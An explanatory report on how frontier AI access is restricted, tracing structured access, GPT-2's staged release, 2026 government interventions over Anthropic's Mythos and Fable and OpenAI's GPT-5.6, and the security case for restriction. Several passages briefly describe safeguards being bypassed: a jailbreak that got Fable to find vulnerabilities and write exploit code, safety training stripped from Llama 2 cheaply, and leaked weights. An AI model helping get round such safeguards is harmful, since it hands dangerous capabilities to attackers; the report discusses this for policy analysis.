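# Restricting Access to Advanced AI: Does It Concentrate Power, and Can It Be Justified?

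## What does it mean to restrict access to advanced AI?

A company or government restricts access to an AI model when it limits who may use the model or which of its capabilities they may use. These restrictions mostly apply to frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached at a given time. For example, a model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who break into it, so its developer may offer that capability only to some customers. Governments have begun to take part in these decisions.

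Defenders of restricted access argue that it keeps dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. Critics object that it gives a few companies and officials power that nobody chose to give them. Which argument is stronger in a given case depends a good deal on what "access" means, because a person can have access to a model in several different ways.

### Weights, hosting and safeguards

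Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model or train it further to change its behavior. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models open source, which overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

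The alternative is hosted access. The model runs on servers that the developer controls, and people send it requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Hosting lets people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Withholding part of a published model is a poor substitute. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft developers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. The model could not produce text as published, but users could find replacement code online and then use it in full.

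Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers add to prevent harmful use. Developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. Outside the model, a separate program screens requests and answers, staff look for suspicious accounts, and the developer may ask users who they are. Shevlane adds that these controls hold only as long as the developer also prevents users from modifying the model or building a copy of it, since a user who can do either can remove them.

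A developer may also use a model heavily without giving anyone outside the company access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may connect them to the company's own code or let them launch training runs. A developer that withholds a model from the public because it is dangerous may therefore use it internally with fewer safeguards than any customer would face.

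### Five levels of access

Debates about release tend to consider two options, hosting a model or publishing its weights. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that this conflates the question of how capable a system may become with the question of who may obtain a given capability. The second question alone has at least five possible answers.

| Level | What a person can do | What the developer can still do |
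|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing directly | Everything, including keeping the model's existence secret |
| Public use with safeguards | Send requests, with refusals in dangerous areas | Log and filter requests, cap their number, close accounts, change or retire the model |
| Trusted access | Send requests, with fewer refusals in a particular field | All of the above, with a verified identity attached, and narrow or end the permission |
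| Early access | Use or test the model before others can | End the preview, but not erase what the early user has learned |
| Possession of the weights | Run, inspect, retrain, copy and pass on the model | Almost nothing with regard to that copy |

At the first level, outsiders may not know that the model exists. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes the extreme case as a fully trained model known only to a select group inside the company. Such a model can still affect everyone else. Kwon and Casper argue that a company using one to speed up its research is shaping which public models will exist later, and when.

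When the public uses a model hosted by its developer, the developer can watch for abuse and act on it. OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-linked hackers who were abusing two of its hosted models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company noted that it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI makes money from hosting models, but the argument does not depend on trusting the company. Monitoring is still incomplete, as Solaiman observes, because a developer cannot fully tell whether approved users are sharing passwords or screens with other people.

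A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to similar requests at different levels of access. When an ordinary user asked for a working exploit for a published software flaw, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it still refused to run the exploit against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber did that. OpenAI reserved this version for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. It trained the version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than the standard one.

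Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides its customers in a similar way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations may use Mythos, while Fable is more widely available. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Vetted customers therefore have hardly any advantage on this kind of work, but they do have one in the few fields where Fable's safeguards limit its help.

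Early access fits the ladder awkwardly because it concerns time more than depth. An early user may only send ordinary requests. Outside evaluators, who test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, sometimes get deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three grades, from black-box access with minimal information, where the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, to white-box access, which includes the model's internals. Governments can be early users too. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a voluntary scheme of this kind. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the US government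 up to 30 days with certain models before even trusted partners receive them.

Toh and Jain list what a developer that hosts its model can do after release, which includes monitoring and limiting usage, revoking access, updating the safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy whose weights someone has downloaded. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited. Weights can also become available before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but by Solaiman's account they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

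### Using a capability and controlling who else may use it

A security tester with trusted access has the power to use the capability, while the company that approved her has the power to decide who else may use it. A gatekeeper is a company or public body with this second kind of power.

Shevlane draws this distinction with terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them gains a *freedom* to use the model as they like, but nobody gains a *power* over how others use it. "Democratising" AI can therefore mean letting many people use it or letting people decide together how it may be used. These two aims can conflict, because no collective rule binds someone who already has a private copy. Shevlane concludes that publishing weights does not share the gatekeeper's power. To share it, a society would have to put the gatekeeper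 under wider rules, for example by having governments or independent bodies set the standards for access.

Shevlane is right about what the downloaders receive, but passes quickly over the developer's loss of the ability to cut off a competitor or a critic. Removing that power is different from sharing it, but removal may be enough for someone who mainly fears the developer's control over access. Against this, Shevlane also argues that wide availability does not necessarily help the weak, because many tools are most useful to people who already have authority. Making handcuffs easy to buy does not spread the power of arrest, and an employee cannot simply start using an AI surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane concludes from these analogies only that wider availability and more equal power have no simple relationship.

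Different people or organizations can hold the two kinds of power, use and control. An ordinary subscriber can only use a model, while a government office that approves a developer's customers may only control who uses it. The developer of an unreleased frontier model has both powers, so concerns about the concentration of power are most serious there. Concentration of power means that a few people or organizations hold a growing share of economic, political or military control, with weaker checks on them.

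### Company choice, law, pressure and cost

Restrictions also differ in where they come from. Some are a company's own choice, as when Anthropic decides which security firms may use Mythos. Others have the force of law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Still others come from informal government pressure. That same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

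Pressure can work without legal authority. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observes that Anthropic could in theory have refused when the White House intervened over Mythos, and that the government's leverage was the threat of a worse relationship. The origin of a restriction affects how people can contest it. A court can examine the authority claimed for a legal order, and a company's terms are at least written down. After a request, an excluded customer may have nothing to challenge and may find nobody who admits to having made the decision.

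Scarcity can also limit access. Large models need expensive hardware, and Solaiman notes that consumer machines are unlikely to run the most powerful ones even when anyone may download them. Hosted use costs money as well. Anthropic charges from $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends to Mythos 5.2 and $40 per million that it returns. A rough way to tell scarcity from restriction is to ask whether more money would solve the problem. It would help a laboratory that cannot afford the computing, but not one that the provider refuses to sell to. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, because a company that is short of computing and also worried about misuse has two reasons to keep its customer list small and may mention only one.

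### Where the dispute began, 2019–2022

Most of today's arguments about restricting access already appeared in early cases, though the models involved were weak by present standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and announced that the company would withhold the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI released a much smaller version instead. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay from the same year, urged the company to release the full model and described the decision as the end of OpenAI's love affair with open source.

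OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights), came out in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out nine months after the first. Meanwhile, four universities studied GPT-2 under research agreements, looking at disinformation, extremist use, bias and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI also monitored public forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion of misuse but very little actual misuse, though it conceded that it could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. Students at two universities replicated the model during the delay, and one group published its version. The episode therefore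 doesn't show whether the caution prevented harm or whether there was little harm to prevent. OpenAI presented the exercise as a "test case" for developers of future models.

In June 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and sold access through a hosted API. It gave three reasons (OpenAI, 2020): revenue would pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves, and a host can respond to unforeseen misuse. Staff reviewed each proposed application before it went live and cut off harmful ones. Restricting access served both safety and commercial goals, so the company's motives have been hard to judge ever since. In September, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services (OpenAI, 2020), an arrangement that went beyond ordinary API access.

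In a 2022 chapter, Shevlane named the GPT-3 approach "structured access", meaning a controlled interaction that prevents users from causing harm or getting around the controls. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at risky tasks, and people could freely modify them once they were released.

### The question in five parts

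Whether restricting access is justified is too broad a question to answer in general. The answer can depend on which capability is restricted, from whom, for how long, who decides, and what check applies to the decision. Withholding a whole model deprives the public of far more than withholding only its ability to write exploits. A nine-month delay also differs from an exclusion with no end date. A check counts only if someone other than the gatekeeper can see the reasons for a decision and change that decision.

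OpenAI decided on its own to withhold the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, from everyone except its research partners for up to nine months. The only checks on this decision were public criticism and the students who rebuilt the model.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as malware analysis, the middle one adds the development of exploits, and the highest allows authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Individuals may apply only for the lowest. By default, an organisation may have up to 75 approved users in the middle tier and 25 in the highest. Nearly everyone enrolled must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. It is unclear how long the restrictions will last. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, an earlier model in the series, it mentioned a goal of opening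 access more broadly but gave no date. Anthropic makes the access decisions, together with the US government for the highest tier. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

The fifth part is hardest to answer when nobody outside the company has access. Kwon and Casper find that regulators cannot determine for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them, so a check would have to begin with companies disclosing this information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities of the models they use in-house, what they use them for, the safety measures around them, and who inside the company governs that use.

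## Who decides today who may use the most capable models?

The developers of the most capable American models still make the first decision about who may use them. The US government began to take part in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models. Within two weeks it also asked OpenAI to release a new model to only a small group of companies. It is hard to tell how much say officials have now, because the rules they agreed on with developers in August are secret.

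### Anthropic chooses its users

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

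Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The launch partners used the model, Mythos, for defensive security work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for use during the preview. It also pledged $4 million to open-source security groups. Google develops its own frontier models, so Anthropic was not simply keeping Mythos from its rivals.

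Within weeks, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to add about 70 companies to the list, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* is the source here and relays a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed official. The objections concerned security and the supply of computing power.

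On June 2 Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of close work with the US government beforehand but not the earlier objection. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

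By Anthropic's own estimate, this was far too few. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It said it could not yet offer these capabilities to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built strong and precise enough safeguards.

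A week later, on June 9, Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which Anthropic presented as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use, went to the public. The main difference was Fable's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. When a request triggered a classifier, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered instead.

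The blocked areas were cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. According to the think tank Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic at first notified Fable users of the switch to the weaker model in every area except distillation. AI researchers protested that the company was misleading them and hampering open-source research. Anthropic apologised and made the distillation switch visible on June 11.

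OpenAI was dividing its users along similar lines with its three levels of access to GPT-5.5.

In May, other developers, including Google, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to let the government evaluate new models before public release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests the models for cybersecurity risks, potential misuse and other threats to national security.

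### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, the day of the Glasswing expansion. He had called off an earlier signing, saying he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

In the order published by the White House, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The test includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

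The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The developer can also choose to work with the government to select those partners, so the order gave officials a possible role in choosing early users from the start. The stated purpose was to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order also directed Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

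Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. An agency cannot cite section 3 as its authority for requiring a licence, but it may have authority under another law, which section 5 leaves intact. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company that officials leave off a list of trusted partners cannot sue under the order.

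### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used another law. On June 12, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included its own foreign employees in the United States.

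Lutnick cited two legal grounds: the department's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls the use of these powers unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the directive in court.

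The directive applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone three days after their launch. Its other models stayed available.

A jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards, had prompted the directive. Researchers at Amazon had found it, and the government learned of their report. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. The administration says Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

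Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and complains that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, eight other models could all do the same exploit task, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. The letter did not specify the government's concern, so it is hard to tell whether officials had a different danger in mind. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in statute.

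Few agencies seem to have formally taken part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

The restrictions came off in stages:

- **June 26:** Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.
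- **June 30:** Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the export controls on both models. Lutnick confirmed that the controls had eased, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, 19 days after the withdrawal.

Mythos 5 returned on different terms from Fable 5. Anthropic restored it for the US organisations that the government had approved on June 26, and was still coordinating with officials about the other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Those partners were therefore still waiting on talks between the company and the government, even though the legal control had ended.

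Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more ordinary programming work. The company promised to give the government early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick referred to a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without giving further detail.

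### The GPT-5.6 preview

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, citing security concerns. Axios described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had acted on Fable after its public release.

On June 26 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved each one. OpenAI described them more mildly, as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve individual customers.

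The limit covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the strongest; Terra, a mid-priced version; and Luna, the cheapest. According to OpenAI, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, at half the cost. Limiting access to Terra therefore held back a cheaper product more than a new level of capability.

Sol was a larger advance. OpenAI judged it better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out full attacks, and placed it below the "critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model. It complied with the government's request because it thought this was the quickest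 way to a broad launch.

CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a wide launch. OpenAI announced the launch that night and released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

A White House official denied that the government had approved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official also said the June 2 order bars mandatory licensing. The denial may be legally correct, since nobody has pointed to a legal order against OpenAI. But it is harder to reconcile with the fact that the company restricted its model at the government's request and released it after the government's tests.

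### Officials and the partner lists

On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which organisations would get early access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was reportedly doing so through Gold Eagle, a new government cybersecurity initiative. News outlets repeated this with different degrees of confidence. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now required government approval. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that the administration was seeking more influence and that future launches "could" require approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

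The claim that official approval is a standing requirement rests on the word of two unnamed people. There is better evidence that officials had already approved particular recipients. For Mythos 5, Lutnick's letter came with a list, and Axios reported that officials also approved recipients for GPT-5.6. It is less clear whether these were two exceptions or the start of a rule for every new partner.

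### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June was ready by early August, and White House staff went over it with the companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the public did not learn which models it covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. The June order had provided only for a classified test, but the administration chose to keep the rest of the framework private too.

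Some companies have discussed taking part in reviews. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and found the process "productive". But CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the administration have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. An outsider who sees a model launch late, or to only a few customers, may therefore be unable to tell whether the company or the government made that choice.

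Two civil-society groups have tried to get the document. The Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the White House asking it to release the document. The Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

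### The autumn accord and Anthropic's pause

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. A report by the news agency IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, sets out four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team is to make sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the safeguards, and an independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

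The signatories wrote that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. The commitments concern how safely a company builds and runs its models. As reported, they do not address who may use a model or what an excluded applicant can do about it.

Anthropic kept the Mythos series for vetted organisations but changed how they get access. It had assembled a group of partners for Mythos Preview. For the current version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says security teams and life scientists can apply through separate verification programmes. It now cites biological as well as cybersecurity risks as its reason for the limits, since a model that helps with biological research might also help someone make a weapon. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default.

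The most recent restriction is Anthropic's own. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the principles he proposes for legislation, which include risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

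The pause has no end date and will last until Anthropic decides that its filters are good enough. Halting general release does not by itself prevent a company from giving a model to vetted customers or using it in-house. Anthropic has announced a smaller, experimental limit on in-house use, under which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

### The cases compared

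The table sets the year's main cases against the five parts of the question.

| Case | Capability | Who is excluded | How long | Who decides | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos models, from April 7 | At first the whole model; since June 9, mainly the cyber and biology help that Fable blocks | Everyone except vetted organisations | No end date | Anthropic, with US officials approving some recipients | Pressure from the government; rejected applicants can only reapply to Anthropic |
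| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The most permissive help with security testing | Everyone without approval for specialised work | As long as OpenAI keeps the tier | OpenAI | No known outside appeal |
| June 12 directive | All of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreigners by its terms, everyone in practice | Fable 5: 19 days. Mythos 5: two weeks or more, depending on the user | The Commerce Secretary | A customer's lawsuit; no interagency review |
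| GPT-5.6 preview, from June 26 | All three versions | Everyone except about 20 companies | 13 days | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Public criticism, including OpenAI's own |
| August framework | Models above a secret cyber threshold | Trusted partners while the government tests; the public until release | Up to 30 days for the government's tests; the rest is unknown | The NSA director decides which models count; developers and officials select partners | A freedom-of-information lawsuit, with key documents still withheld |
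| Pause announced November 30 | New frontier models | The general public | Until Anthropic's misuse filters improve | Anthropic | No known outside body that can end or extend it |

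## Why keep a dangerous capability with a few actors?

The security case for restricting access has four premises: some capabilities would let a few people do great harm, some people would use them that way, defences take time to build, and a release cannot always be undone. If all four are true of a capability, keeping it with a small group for a while could prevent irreparable harm. How well the premises hold depends on the capability, and they hold quite differently for hacking and biological weapons, the two dangers Anthropic cites for restricting Mythos.

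### The four premises

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining that anyone could set off an atomic bomb with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments might ban physics research or confiscate glass, but Bostrom expects that the secret would get out and that people would destroy many cities. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but nobody knew in advance that bombs would be hard to make.

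Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

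Some people seek mass destruction. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the cult did this with limited expertise. The threat of punishment does little to deter such groups.

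Bostrom estimates that halving the number of attackers would cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be, so devastating civilisation might take one attacker or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the outcome changes in 5% to 10% of cases.

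Restricting access reduces the number of people who have a dangerous capability, and cutting that number from a million to a thousand could matter a great deal. Bostrom gives the example of a dangerous biological technique that at first requires specialist skills and equipment. For a few years, screening staff at the relevant laboratories could reduce the risk and leave time to build more lasting protection. He regards secrecy as a stopgap, since other people will eventually make the same discovery. If anyone could then cause mass destruction with common materials, he sees no general protection short of constant surveillance. The security case for restricting access can therefore also support much more power over ordinary people than limiting who can use an AI model would involve.

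Defences are slow for different reasons in different fields. Hendrycks and colleagues note that power grids and water systems may run software with known flaws for years or decades. Some cannot stop for repairs, some depend on old components, and some use software whose developer has gone out of business. Flaws in a web browser such as Chrome can be fixed much sooner because it receives frequent updates.

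The premise that release is irreversible applies mainly to model weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Developers can therefore learn little about altered copies by testing the original model. Irreversibility is a weaker reason to exclude people from a hosted model, because the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

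### How the number of users affects the risk

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a million people can use a model, that 1 in 100,000 is malicious, and that each malicious user has a 1% chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic attack. The chance that all ten malicious users fail in a year is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one success is about 9.6%. Over ten years, it rises to 63%.

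Now suppose only 1,000 people have access, with the same proportion of malicious users. The chance that the group contains a malicious user is about 1%, and that user would have a 1% chance of succeeding. The yearly risk is therefore about 0.01%, roughly a thousandth of what it was.

The small group looks much less safe under some other assumptions:

| Assumption | Yearly chance of at least one success |
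|---|---|
| 1,000 users, with vetting that removes nine in ten malicious applicants | 0.001% |
| 1,000 users, including one infiltrator whom vetting missed | 1% |
| 1,000 users, with a 5% chance that the weights leak and the million-user risk returns | 0.5% |
| 1,000 users, while ten excluded attackers use another model that gives each a 0.5% chance | 4.9% |
| One million users, whose defensive work cuts each attacker's chance to 0.4% | 3.9% |

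Vetting helps, but a gang or spy agency may deliberately try to join the group, so applicants can't be treated as a random sample. One such member raises the small starting risk a hundredfold, and a leak would raise it even more. Leaks are a realistic worry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and that within a week users had posted them on several websites.

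Substitute models can undo most of the benefit of restriction. If excluded attackers can find another model half as useful to them, restriction only cuts the risk from 9.6% to 4.9%. Wide access could then be safer if it strengthened defences enough. It is safer with the numbers in the table, but nobody has measured the real values.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that all ten attackers rely on one method, which has a 1% chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none. The chance of at least one success is then 1% rather than 9.6%, but any success means ten successful attacks. Correlation therefore makes a disaster less likely but much larger, while the average number of successful attacks stays the same.

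### Non-proliferation and licensing

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include a former chief executive of Google, argue that technologies with both civilian and military uses should spread widely if they help defenders more than attackers, but should be restricted if they favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI help with biological weapons and with attacks on critical infrastructure.

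The proposal is based on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, developers would guard their model weights, and hosted models would have safeguards and checks on customers. States would also agree to ban the release of weights for any model that matches an expert virologist. The comparison with uranium fits chips better than weights, because inspectors can count chips but can't count the copies of a file.

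Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. A policy that also excludes allied governments, universities or ordinary businesses needs further justification. Their proposal does not require one country or company to hold the most capable AI alone, and they argue against attempting that. They think protecting American laboratories against a superpower's spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers.

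Anderljung and colleagues considered government licences in 2023. They worried that developers might miss a dangerous capability before release, that users would get around safeguards, and that models would spread quickly. Training a leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. A licence to deploy would resemble the approval a new drug needs before sale. They also discussed a licence to develop, because someone could steal a model, or its developer could use it internally, before release. One precedent was the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens to register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections.

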